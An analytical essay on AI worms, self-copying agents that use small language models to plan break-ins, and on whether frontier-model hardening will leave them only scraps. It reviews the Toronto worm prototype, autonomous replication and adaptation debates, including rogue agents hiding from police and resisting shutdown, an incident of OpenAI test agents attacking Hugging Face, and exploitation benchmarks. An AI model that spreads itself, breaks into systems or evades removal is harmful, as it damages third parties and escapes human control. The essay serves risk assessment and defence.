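# Can specialised small AI models still break in, spread and hide once frontier models strengthen the defences?

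## What AI worms are and how the dispute arose

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without human help. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted the UK's National Health Service. Later that year, the NotPetya worm caused more than $10 billion in losses worldwide. Both worms used the same software flaw, and a fix had been available for months before either struck.

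Every copy of a conventional worm repeats an attack that its designer wrote in advance. The University of Toronto professor David Lie told Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*, that such worms could only follow certain instructions from their designer. This makes them fast and cheap to run, but brittle. WannaCry reached 150 countries through a single flaw, according to CleverHans, the website of a Toronto research group, but machines whose owners had fixed that flaw were safe from it.

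Like older worms, an AI worm copies itself from machine to machine, but it uses a language model to plan how to get into each one. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe the prototype at the centre of the dispute, which they built at the University of Toronto and partner institutions. They call this kind of planning "generated logic", in contrast to the "encoded logic" of older worms. A language model by itself only produces text, so the worm wraps it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a working loop. The harness collects information about a target and passes it to the model, which proposes an approach. The harness then tries that approach and reports the result, and the model revises its plan if the attempt failed. The same worm therefore attacks machines with different operating systems and flaws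 in different ways, and fixing one flaw blocks only the path that relied on it.

Where the model runs matters as much as how well it reasons. Most people use language models that run on a company's computers, so every request passes through the company. It can limit the number of requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and train the model to refuse some requests. Derelict, who writes on the forum LessWrong, ran into such controls while preparing *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* (2026). Anthropic's Claude kept flagging questions about the Toronto paper, while Google's Gemini discussed it readily. These controls vary between companies, but they exist wherever a company runs the model for its users.

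Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers set during training, and run them on their own hardware or someone else's. The maker cannot then take the copy back, see what users ask of it or cut off their access. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, need far more hardware than an ordinary machine has, so a worm that carries its own model has to carry a small one. The Toronto prototype used an open-weight model, which the researchers have not named, that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU). The worm ran the model on machines it had taken over, so each further infection would cost an attacker nothing.

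### Three skills and the defences against them

A worm has to exploit, replicate and evade. Exploitation means using a weakness in a system to gain control that its owner did not grant. It often happens in two stages, first a foothold with few rights and then full administrative control. Replication means setting up a working copy of the worm on the new machine. An AI worm can do this in two ways, because its harness is a small bundle of files and its model is a large one. If the new machine has a suitable GPU, the worm can install both there. If not, it installs only the harness, and the new copy sends its queries back to a machine that has a suitable GPU. Evasion means remaining undetected or surviving attempts at removal.

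Defenders classify weaknesses by who knows about them and who can fix them. A known flaw is one that somebody has publicly disclosed, such as a fault in a home router that the manufacturer describes in a security notice. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, such as a fault in a web browser that a criminal has found but the browser's developers have not. A misconfiguration is a mistake in how somebody set up a system, such as leaving the factory password on a security camera. A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw, and a phone's overnight update usually contains several. Hardening is the wider work of finding and removing weaknesses before an attacker uses them, as when a company pays outsiders to attack its network and then fixes the weaknesses they exploited.

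Known flaws, zero-days and misconfigurations need different remedies. A patch fixes a known flaw only on the machines where someone installs it. No patch exists for a zero-day when an attacker first uses it. A misconfiguration usually remains after updates because the software is working as its makers intended, so the owner has to change the setting. A "known" flaw is one known to the public, though not necessarily to the model. Guan and colleagues report that their prototype used published notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. This is evidence that the prototype can use public information quickly, but not that a small model can discover zero-days.

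### What "specialised small model" can mean

"Small" models are those that can run on one GPU or a consumer device, which in most of the relevant studies means about 30 billion parameters or fewer. "Specialised" is harder to define because people use it for three different arrangements.

The simplest kind is a small general model, trained for all-round use and run without modification. Only its task is specialised. A small model with further training is specialised in the strict sense, because training on examples of one kind of work, such as security testing, has changed its parameters. A small general model in a purpose-built harness keeps its original parameters, and all the specialisation is in the surrounding software.

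The Toronto worm belongs to the last kind. Guan and colleagues list the problems a single-GPU model has with security tasks. It loses track of long jobs, retries approaches that have already failed, forgets details it found earlier, writes faulty code and lacks specialist knowledge. Earlier researchers had concluded for similar reasons that such models were not a serious threat. The Toronto team hypothesises that the models mainly lacked information and could already reason and decide well enough. Their harness therefore splits the work into phases, records discoveries and supplies technical guidance when the model needs it. The prototype's success fits that hypothesis, but the prototype combined one model with one harness, and its success doesn't show how much each contributed.

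Confusing these arrangements leads to bad inferences. Skill gained through further training is specific to one set of parameters, so the training has to be repeated when a better small model appears. A harness can be moved to the newer model with much less work. Harnesses also help large models, so comparing a small model in an elaborate harness with a frontier model that has hardly any tools reveals little about how the models themselves differ in ability. Testing a general model in a harness also doesn't directly show what further training would add.

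### How the dispute arose

The dispute began with tests for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a broader concept than a worm. Kinniment and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* for an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new difficulties in the outside world. They worked at ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. They built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks relevant to ARA, and the agents completed only the easiest. The team still expected further training of the same models to produce much more competent agents, even if that training did not target ARA, and did not think their tests could rule out ARA in the next generation of models. ARC Evals presented the work as a pilot for evaluations that would give early warning of dangerous models.

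One of the organisation's researchers then tried to define where the danger would begin. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a note its author calls rough and personal, sets the threshold at an agent that can earn more than it spends, buy computing power with the surplus, install itself there and cope with moderate changes in its surroundings. The agent must also be able to hide well enough that the police are unlikely to find it, or to withstand fairly serious attempts to shut it down. No laboratory can test that last ability directly, so the threshold requires only that the agent be "plausibly" resilient.

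The agent described in the note pays for the computers it uses. Theft of computers, through known flaws and poorly managed data centres, appears as an alternative under one "borderline" task among many.

In 2024 *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, warned about AI agents that could copy themselves and adapt. It argued that if a GPU costs a dollar an hour to rent and an agent can reliably earn more than that, the agent can pay for a second copy of itself, and the number of copies grows roughly exponentially until something limits it. If the underlying model were open-weight, nobody could recall it. The post gave a 60 per cent chance that agents with full adaptation, including the ability to hide and to resist shutdown, would set off a gradual and irreversible loss of human control, and it called for a nonproliferation treaty.

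The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that he thought the opposite. He expected such agents to live at the fringes of society and spend their effort fending off people who wanted to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far less computing power. He added that ARA had started as a benchmark, a measurable stand-in for other dangers, but people had come to treat it as a danger in its own right. Others in the discussion took positions in between. One thought rogue agents of about human ability might be hard to eradicate even with a concerted global effort, but accepted that the world could keep them away from most GPUs.

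Most of that exchange concerned agents able to compete with the leading laboratories, or at least to support themselves. The Toronto preprint of June 2026 shifted attention to a worm that neither earned money nor improved its own model, yet spread within seven days to an average of 61.8 per cent of a deliberately vulnerable 33-machine test network. Lie called the work a "wake-up call" in his interview with Mogensen, and pointed out that AI can help to repair weaknesses as well as attack them. In early August Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in *Import AI 467* that people might need to release AI agents onto the internet to work against hostile ones, like white blood cells in the body.

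Derelict became interested in AI worms after agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. By Derelict's account, OpenAI had deployed tens of thousands of agents, about 700 took part directly, and each stopped working when its computing budget ran out. Derelict wondered what would have happened if the agents had been able to copy themselves, searched the literature and found the Toronto preprint, by then two months old. In *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, Derelict, a self-described outsider to cybersecurity, walks through the preprint and warns that although the prototype had no aim beyond replication, it would be trivial for a malicious person to add one.

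In the discussion below the post, a commenter believed that the worm copied only its harness and relied on a central computer for the model. Derelict queried this, and the commenter withdrew the claim, agreeing that the worm had also set up its own model on GPU machines it had taken over. One real objection remained, which was that the researchers had given practically every machine in the network some weakness. The experiment therefore did not test whether the worm could find the few vulnerable machines in a mostly hardened network while defenders watched and responded. The same commenter still put the chance of such worms appearing in the wild by the end of 2027 at 80 per cent, and expected them to be a major nuisance, though perhaps not much worse than conventional attacks.

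The day after Derelict's post, another LessWrong user published a long reply that revived Ngo's side of the 2024 debate. It concluded that replicating agents of this kind are very unlikely to pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, largely because frontier models will have more computing power and will be working for the defence. AI worms could still be common even if that conclusion is right. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, another forum post from 2026, combines the two views. It expresses doubt that a lone rogue agent could earn enough to sustain itself in a crowded market for AI labour, but calls AI worms "basically bound to happen".

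The disagreement is sharpest in the comments under the reply, where Derelict objected that the worms are not in a race with frontier models. Derelict argued that they are specialists that only need to be good at exploitation, replication and evasion, and that they run on stolen resources while defenders have to pay for theirs. The reply's author agreed that worms need these three skills, but argued that how good an attacker is at each depends on what it is attacking. On this view, worms built on lesser models will stop being good at them once frontier models set the standard of defence.

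The dispute is over whether small models, in any of the three arrangements, can match frontier models at exploitation, replication and evasion against systems that frontier models have already hardened. Both sides can accept evidence that small models succeed today against networks as their owners left them, so that evidence cannot settle the dispute.

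## The argument that attack skill depends on the defence

The fullest case that small-model worms will fail comes from the LessWrong reply to Derelict and its author's later comments. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Skill at attack is relative to the target. A worm is good at exploitation, replication and evasion only against particular systems with particular defences.
2. Frontier models will attack systems repeatedly, and other frontier models will repair what the attacks expose.
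3. A system that withstands a frontier model also withstands weaker models.
4. Worms built on weaker models will therefore find only scraps, meaning machines and computing power that nobody cared enough to protect.

The author still expects such worms to be a slight improvement on those that already exist, and forecasts that rogue agents will never hold more than 1 per cent of the computing power used to run AI models.

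The first premise is close to a truism for exploitation. WannaCry, for example, failed against patched machines. The premise applies less well to the other two skills. Repairing software makes a machine harder to break into, but it does little to stop a worm copying files on a machine it already controls. The reply's claim about evasion is a separate one, that owners who could rent out their computing power will notice when it goes missing and will use more capable AI to remove the worm.

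The second premise is a forecast that predates the present dispute. In *AI Replication*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) predicted that once models could find and exploit flaws, people would use the same ability to harden the affected systems. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) imagined a routine of "continuous discovery/continuous repair" in which AI fixes flaws before software reaches its users, though they called all their forecasts speculation. The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic in *The Coming Hackastrophe*. Security experts have told him that holes in insecure systems are much easier to find and use than to patch.

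Derelict challenged the second premise by asking how much of this defensive work is happening now, and cited the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that laboratories were doing the opposite. By the reply's own account, the forecast could fail if AI companies neglect their own security, or if regulation stops them from deploying frontier models, which would leave weaker agents without strong opponents.

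### The comparison with efficient markets

The reply's author supports the conclusion with a comparison to financial markets. In an efficient market, prices already reflect what traders know, so only someone who knows more than the best-informed traders can expect to find a bargain. Whether a market is efficient therefore depends on how much the trader knows. The author likewise expects a weak model to find almost no computing power worth stealing, because stronger models will already have secured it.

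This works well for expensive hardware. A data centre full of GPUs earns money every hour, so an owner who ignores a theft loses a lot, while wiping and restarting the machines costs much less. It also works for widely used software, where many people search for the same flaws and one fix can protect every user who installs it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and servers, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that the project received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months of 2026, and that every one involved AI. Few easily exploited flaws can remain in software that is searched this heavily.

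The comparison with a market fails when the people who find a flaw don't fix it. A trader who spots an underpriced share buys it, which pushes the price up. An attacker who spots a flaw has no reason to repair it, and a defender who spots one on a stranger's machine usually has no right to. The machine's owner may not care, because an infected security camera, for example, still records video, and most of the harm falls on whoever the worm attacks next.

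*Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* argues that much of the modern world is insecure because nobody has had a reason to attack it. Its examples include unpatched email servers, internet clock radios and toy drones. High attack costs have protected these devices, but an AI worm lowers those costs by running on stolen computers. A clock radio's computing power is worth almost nothing on the market, but a worm may still be able to use the radio to reach the next machine. Vulnerable targets may also be common. One commenter under *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* guessed that about half of US organisations would fall to a worm that carried only a library of known exploits.

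### What the third premise requires

Even on a system that frontier models attack and repair, the argument holds only if every flaw the small model can use is among those that the frontier model found and somebody fixed. It isn't enough for the frontier model to be better on average. Suppose a frontier model finds 900 of a system's 1,000 flaws, all 900 are fixed, and a small model finds 50. If 45 of those 50 are among the 900, the small model still has five possible ways in.

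A failed attack by a frontier model is also limited evidence that a system is safe. It shows that one model, with a certain budget, found no way into one version of the system with one set of settings. Another run of the same model might try a different approach, and the next update might change the system.

In an example with invented numbers, a system starts with 1,000 flaws. Each time a frontier model checks the system, it has a 30% chance of finding each remaining flaw, and the owner fixes every flaw it finds. The chance that a flaw survives ten checks is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so about 28 flaws remain.

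A weaker attacker then makes 500 tries, each with a 1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. The chance of missing a particular flaw every time is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is below 1 per cent, so the attacker finds nearly all 28. The 500 weak tries search more thoroughly than the frontier model's ten passes, even though the frontier model was 30 times as likely to find each flaw in a single pass. A worm that pays nothing for its computing power can make many tries, although each one gives defenders another chance to notice it.

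The result changes if the remaining flaws are harder for weak models too. If each try has a 0.01 per cent chance of finding a given flaw, the attacker has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding it in 500 tries, and finds about 1.4 of the 28 flaws on average. There is good reason to expect something like this, because real flaws differ in difficulty and repeated passes remove the easy ones first.

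Repeated passes can also miss the same flaws. Suppose the frontier model can never find 100 of the 1,000 flaws, and finds each of the other 900 with probability one-third. The first pass still finds about 300 flaws, as before, so the owner cannot tell from that result whether some flaws will never be found. But after ten passes, about 116 flaws remain, compared with 28 if every flaw could be found.

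| Illustrative case | Flaws remaining | Attacker finds, at 1% per try | Attacker finds, at 0.01% per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passes, no blind spot | 28 | 28 | 1.4 |
| Twenty passes, no blind spot | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Ten passes, blind spot of 100 flaws | 116 | 115 | 5.6 |
| Twenty passes, blind spot of 100 flaws | 100 | 100 | 4.9 |

Doubling the number of passes removes almost all the flaws if the defending model has no blind spot, and the attacker's skill then hardly matters, but the extra passes achieve little if it has one. The argument therefore depends on whether strong and weak models miss the same flaws. The third premise is roughly right if small models can hardly ever find what a frontier model overlooks, but it is wrong if they have different blind spots, however much better frontier models are on average.

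Curl's recent history offers some evidence. In August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos, a frontier model known for finding software flaws, reported no further flaws in curl, and that OpenAI's Codex Security also listed none. AISLE, a company that sells automated flaw-finding, then ran its own system on the code. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026), its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reports that AISLE submitted 29 findings and that curl's maintainers confirmed six as vulnerabilities within days.

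Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) then announced an early October release with fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities, including one "rather significant" flaw. In November, Anthropic's own scanning service reported another 45 suspected vulnerabilities, and Stenberg writes that the maintainers confirmed five of them. An empty list from a frontier model clearly had not meant that the flaws were gone, since even that model's maker later found more.

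This does not show that a small model could have broken in. Fort does not name the model behind AISLE's curl findings, and AISLE had the source code, which a worm probing a stranger's network may not have. All six of its findings were low-severity flaws, as were all five from November. Fort says the remaining flaws in curl tend to be in narrow configurations and subtle interactions. We would expect this pattern if repeated searching had removed the easier and more dangerous flaws first, and to that extent curl supports the reply as well as its critics. Some of the later findings may also be in new code, since curl's developers make about 11 changes a day.

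### Objections in principle

Even a system with few flaws may not be safe, because an attacker needs only one way in. In the example where the attacker finds 1.4 flaws on average, it has about a three-in-four chance of finding at least one. The first of defenders' two replies is that this advantage shrinks as both sides search harder. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) sets out this idea, which comes from work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. If neither side searches much, the defender is unlikely to have found the flaw that the attacker finds, but a defender that searches enough can plausibly find every flaw.

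In a simple model, more searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If attacker and defender each independently find a share *x* of *N* flaws, the attacker can use the ones it found and the defender missed, which number *N* × *x* × (1 − *x*) on average. With 1,000 flaws, that is 90 when both sides find 10 per cent, 250 when both find half, 10 when both find 99 per cent, and 0.1 when both find 99.99 per cent. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds the condition that companies must invest in defence.

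The other reply is that an attacker usually needs more than one flaw. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that the Firefox browser runs each website in a separate compartment, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with a flaw in the compartment. If each layer of defence independently stops nine attacks in ten, three layers let through one attack in 1,000 and six let through one in a million, so adding three layers offsets a thousandfold increase in attacks.

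*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which attackers race to get past each defence before defenders detect them. It also notes that defenders can slow the race, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions. However, the calculation is reliable only to the extent that the defences are independent, and one stolen administrator password may let an attacker past several at once.

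Another objection is that repairs introduce new flaws, so repeated passes may never remove them all. According to Stenberg, the change proposed in one of Anthropic's 45 reports to curl would have created the vulnerability the report described. Fixes can also be incomplete, and attackers can read the announcements of them. Stenberg writes that as soon as the project announces a set of fixes, an "army" of researchers uses AI models to check them for omissions and look for similar mistakes elsewhere.

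Bad repairs tend to slow the removal of flaws rather than stop it. If one fix in ten added a new flaw to the illustrative system, about 43 flaws would remain after ten passes instead of 28. The total would stop falling only if each fix added at least one flaw on average. Maintainers can also check repairs before releasing them, as curl's maintainers did when they rejected the backwards repair.

New code is a more lasting problem. If developers added 20 flaws between passes, the number remaining after each pass would settle at about 47 rather than zero. Mozilla argues that "the defects are finite", but concedes in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, with flaws multiplying as fast as the ability to find them. The best answer in support of the reply is that developers could search code for flaws before releasing it, as Schneier, Adkins and Evron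 envisage. That could reduce the number of flaws that remain, but only in code from developers who do this.

Some break-ins rely on a stolen password or a misconfiguration rather than a software flaw. Rohlf observes that outsiders usually cannot study a target closely enough to exploit its software reliably, and that human attackers often turn to phishing (tricking people into giving them access) or to insiders. More secure software could lead worms to use these methods too.

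One answer on behalf of the reply is that the second premise is about attacking whole systems, so a frontier model testing a company's live network would try weak passwords and careless settings along with everything else. But somebody has to find and correct bad settings on each network separately, whereas a fix to curl protects everyone who installs it. This kind of hardening therefore costs far more per machine, and small organisations are the least likely to pay for it.

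AI might bring that cost down. In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggests that models could watch for suspicious commands, take over tasks that would otherwise require giving employees broad access, write detailed permission rules and investigate alerts. These measures address passwords and access directly. Shlegeris was writing about insiders at AI companies, though, and was very unsure whether the measures would cut the overall risk radically. One commenter objected that much of security is non-technical, and that the hard part is working out how people can do their jobs with less access and then persuading them to work that way. Another warned that attackers would target the security models.

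Derelict's own objection is that worms are specialists. If a small model trained for attack notices things that a general model overlooks, it can use some flaws that the frontier model did not find. Some evidence supports this. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* found that the ranking of models changed completely from one security task to another. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites IBM security models with 4 to 20 billion parameters that matched or beat frontier models on several benchmarks. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

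The company also has evidence from working software. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* describes three more flaws, at least one of them serious, that AISLE's system found in the operating system FreeBSD after Anthropic had used Mythos there and the showcase flaw had been patched. AISLE says it uses widely available or open-source-derived models, so its advantage seems to come partly from the harness and security expertise. Fort claims to match Mythos at finding flaws but makes no such claim about turning them into working attacks, which a worm has to do.

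*Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated* raises a further doubt about Fort's earlier tests, which gave small models the relevant code and hints. When the security company Semgrep tested other models with much less help, none found the two flaws it was testing for.

Defenders can use specialists too. AISLE's findings led to repairs, and defenders can run the same open-weight models as attackers. The third premise is more defensible if the system has to withstand every model available to its defenders, large and small, in a range of harnesses, which is a much harder test than withstanding one frontier model. Even that test leaves out a specialist that an attacker has trained privately, or a worm that changes as it spreads.

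The last objection is that the "weaker" attacker may not be much weaker if open-weight models are close behind the frontier. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that having large companies' models report malicious requests would help for "a few months at best", because locally run models would not report them. It adds that nobody can remove the ability to attack without also removing the ability to repair, since both rely on the same knowledge.

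*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) examines the case where progress in a field nears a ceiling. The leader then has little or no performance advantage, so the outcome depends on whether the ability favours attack or defence.

Against this, finding flaws may favour defenders once everyone's models can find all of them. If flaws are finite, defenders who search first can leave attackers nothing to find. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. A worm that carries its own model is also further behind the frontier than open-weight models in general, because its model has to be small. A narrow gap between small and frontier models would still hurt defenders by leaving them less time to install each fix before small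 models can find the same flaw.

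## How small and frontier models compare at exploitation

How far small models trail frontier models depends on how they break in. Writing a new attack from a description of a flaw takes much more skill than using a published attack on a machine whose owner never installed the fix. An AI worm could spread by either method, and researchers have tested models on both.

### Writing a new attack

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 898 real flaws in widely used software. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received the software's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had two hours and one attempt to produce an attack that ran code without permission.

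The models worked in general coding harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and the AI companies switched off their misuse filters. The academic authors designed the test, but staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped run some of the experiments. In the main runs, the researchers turned off standard protections, such as randomising where a program keeps its code and data in memory. They then repeated every successful task with the protections on.

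| Model | Flaws exploited, protections off | Of those, still exploited with protections on | Break-ins through any flaw, protections off | Estimated spending on the whole test per flaw exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 | $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 | $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 | $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 | $670 |
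| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 9 | $440 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 11 | $1,430 |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited far more flaws than the other models. The gap was largest in the Linux kernel, where they exploited 12 and 22 flaws respectively and no other model exploited more than one. Turning on the protections widened the gap. Mythos Preview still exploited 29 per cent of the flaws it had exploited without them, GPT-5.5 18 per cent and GPT-5.4 6 per cent, while the other four models went from 38 successes in total to none. This supports the view that stronger defences hurt weaker attackers most, although these were general protections, not repairs made by a frontier model.

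None of the seven models was small. GLM-5.1, the only one with open weights, is far too large to run on a single GPU. A small general model would probably have exploited even fewer flaws. Low scores did not always mean a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23 for the same reason.

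An ordinary attacker would also struggle to use the strongest models this way. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack, and the filters stopped 88 per cent of attempts before the model took any action. An attacker who runs an open-weight model avoids such filters.

Models often exploited a different flaw from the one the researchers had given them. A worm can use either, so the number of break-ins through any flaw may be the more relevant measure. GPT-5.5 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on this measure, and the weaker models also did better, though they remained far behind. Some of these break-ins may have relied on the models' existing knowledge of flaws in old versions of the software.

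The results are also a partial test of the premise that a system that withstands a frontier model will withstand weaker ones. The five weaker models exploited 61 different flaws between them, and the two leading models together exploited all but four of these. The leading models differed much more from each other, since Mythos Preview missed 29 of the 120 flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited.

If owners had fixed every flaw that Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 could exploit, the weaker models would have had almost no way in, although fixing only those that Mythos Preview could exploit would have left many open to GPT-5.5. The four exceptions may be partly luck, since each model had only one attempt per flaw. But the weaker models were all large general ones, and a small specialist might fail on different flaws.

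### Using a known flaw

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), from Fudan University and partner institutions, tested 19 open-weight and proprietary models on easier targets. They built 300 servers around 30 publicly known flaws, each of which could let an outsider run code on the server. Every server ran one vulnerable service alongside one or three services with no known flaws. Each model received only the server's network address and worked in a general-purpose harness with standard security tools. It succeeded if it gained control of the server.

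Success rates ranged from 10.7 to 69.3 per cent and tended to rise with a model's general ability. The best model succeeded about 6.5 times as often as the worst, compared with nearly 40 times in *ExploitGym*. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of models, but we expect a narrower gap when the flaws are already public. Even the weakest model broke into about one server in nine, which could be enough for a worm on a network with many unpatched machines.

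The servers had standard memory protections switched on, but these block only some kinds of attack. There were no decoys or active defences, which Luo and colleagues say would affect success rates in the real world. They also found that frontier models failed mainly because of inadequate tools and mistakes in using them, rather than weak reasoning, so better harnesses might raise the scores without any change to the models.

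A small model has matched a much larger one on the related task of breaking in and copying itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a Palisade Research study that scored the two steps together, a 27-billion-parameter model and GPT-5.4 each succeeded 33 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 per cent of the time. But GPT-5.4 exploited more than three times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 in *ExploitGym*, so a model's rank at one kind of exploitation seems to be a poor guide to its rank at another.

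Cheaper attacks could also change who gets attacked. *Offense at Scale*, an essay by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, argues that many organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity". For example, expert hackers may leave a software company with 50 employees alone only because they have more valuable targets. If AI does the expert work, such companies become worth attacking.

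Irregular gives no cost figures, but estimates in *ExploitGym* suggest that strong models can be cheaper for writing new attacks. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task and GLM-5.1 about $6, but GPT-5.5 succeeded so much more often that its cost per exploited flaw was less than a fifth of GLM-5.1's. Cost matters less to the designer of a worm that runs on stolen computers.

### What further training adds

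*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) scored each stage of an attack separately to find where older models went wrong. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, in 12 vulnerable scenarios. The models were especially poor at deciding which weakness to attack next and at writing the exploit, averaging about 0.25 on each. Researchers have since tried to train small models in these skills.

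In *Pen-Strategist*, Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model to plan penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that look for weaknesses. The training data came from attacks on practice machines. On machines not used in training, the model's planning score rose from 0.39 to 0.73, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.65 and GPT-5 at 0.62. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, so they were well behind the frontier models in *ExploitGym*. Three of the four authors work at the University of Sydney and one at the company Catharsis. They have released their data and code, and the paper does not promote a commercial product.

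The planning score was GPT-4o's rating of how closely a plan matched a reference answer. The researchers had used the same judge and criteria to reward the trained model during training, so it, unlike the other models, had been trained for this exact test. The gap was much smaller in a blind comparison by 12 security experts. Across 60 rankings, they put the trained model first only 3.4 percentage points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference of about two rankings.

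Ginige and colleagues also tested the trained model on six practice machines. They replaced GPT-5 with the trained model in three existing harnesses that had used GPT-5 for planning, which raised the share of subtasks completed by 43 to 53 per cent. Two of the three harnesses then did better than Claude Code working alone. This test is closer to a real break-in, but completing more subtasks does not always mean getting in, and the trained model handled only the planning.

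Training did not always make up for a model's smaller size. The same method doubled the planning score of an 8-billion-parameter model, from 0.16 to 0.33, but the 14-billion-parameter model had scored 0.39 before training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), mostly at Cisco, found something similar in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on known flaws to draft exploits, and had GPT-5.2 score the drafts out of 26. On flaws that let an attacker run code, training raised its score from 6.6 to 9.4. A 30-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 10.4 without the extra training, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored 17.0.

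On flaws that expose files, training lowered the model's score from 13.5 to 10.2. These scores are only a loose guide to attack skill, because they also rewarded safe behaviour and clear documentation, and nobody ran the exploits. Cisco describes the model as a research prototype that it does not intend to sell.

The case for specialised models looks stronger for finding flaws. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify 150 pieces of source code as vulnerable or safe. The researchers work for SuperIntel, which developed the specialised models, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The company's defence model raised 7 false alarms, compared with 11 for OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and 31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

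But the defence model found only 66 of the 78 real flaws, while Sonnet 4.6 found 72 and Opus 4.7 found 71. A software maintainer who has to check every report may prefer fewer false alarms, but an attacker may prefer to find more flaws. SuperIntel's model started from an 80-billion-parameter model, so it is larger than most small models in this debate, although it ran on a single data-centre GPU. The commercial models were fairly recent, but the researchers could not access Mythos.

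*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust high scores on detecting vulnerable code. The researchers trained five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters to tell vulnerable code from unrelated safe code. The models seemed to learn well, raising false alarms on only 22 to 30 per cent of the safe examples. But when they were shown patched code, in which developers had fixed a flaw and left most of the rest unchanged, they flagged 94 to 95 per cent of it as vulnerable.

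The models had apparently learned what sort of code tends to contain flaws, but could not tell whether a flaw was there. Harmless changes, such as renaming a function, also lowered their scores. Training them to explain their reasoning reduced false alarms on patched code to 40 to 65 per cent, but they then missed 31 to 54 per cent of the real flaws. Wrong labels in the data may explain some of the errors.

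This weakness matters for hardened systems because much of their code has been patched. A worm relying on such a model would waste many attempts on flaws that no longer exist. It might still get in eventually, since it can find out whether an attack works by trying it. Huang and colleagues tested only whether models could detect flaws.

### What the harness adds

Dahiya and colleagues also tested models on web applications, where most of the improvement came from the harness. They built five applications containing 118 flaws and tested Claude Code on them. With only a simple prompt, it found 17 flaws. Adding standard security tools raised this to 36, and adding a harness with a set procedure for each type of flaw raised it to 83. Another version, which used fixed rules instead of the model's judgement to confirm each flaw, found 68.

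The harness looks even better in the paper's abstract, which gives success rates of 4 to 8 per cent with a simple prompt and 10 to 19 per cent with tools. But the counts for the five applications work out at 14 per cent with a simple prompt and 31 per cent with tools.

Dahiya and colleagues conclude that cybersecurity needs specialised models, but their web results are better evidence for specialised harnesses. Claude improved with the harness and no further training, and SuperIntel's own attack model found a similar number of flaws when it replaced Claude. The choice of model still mattered. Using the same harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 flaws, compared with Claude's 83, and it lost track of the task in longer runs.

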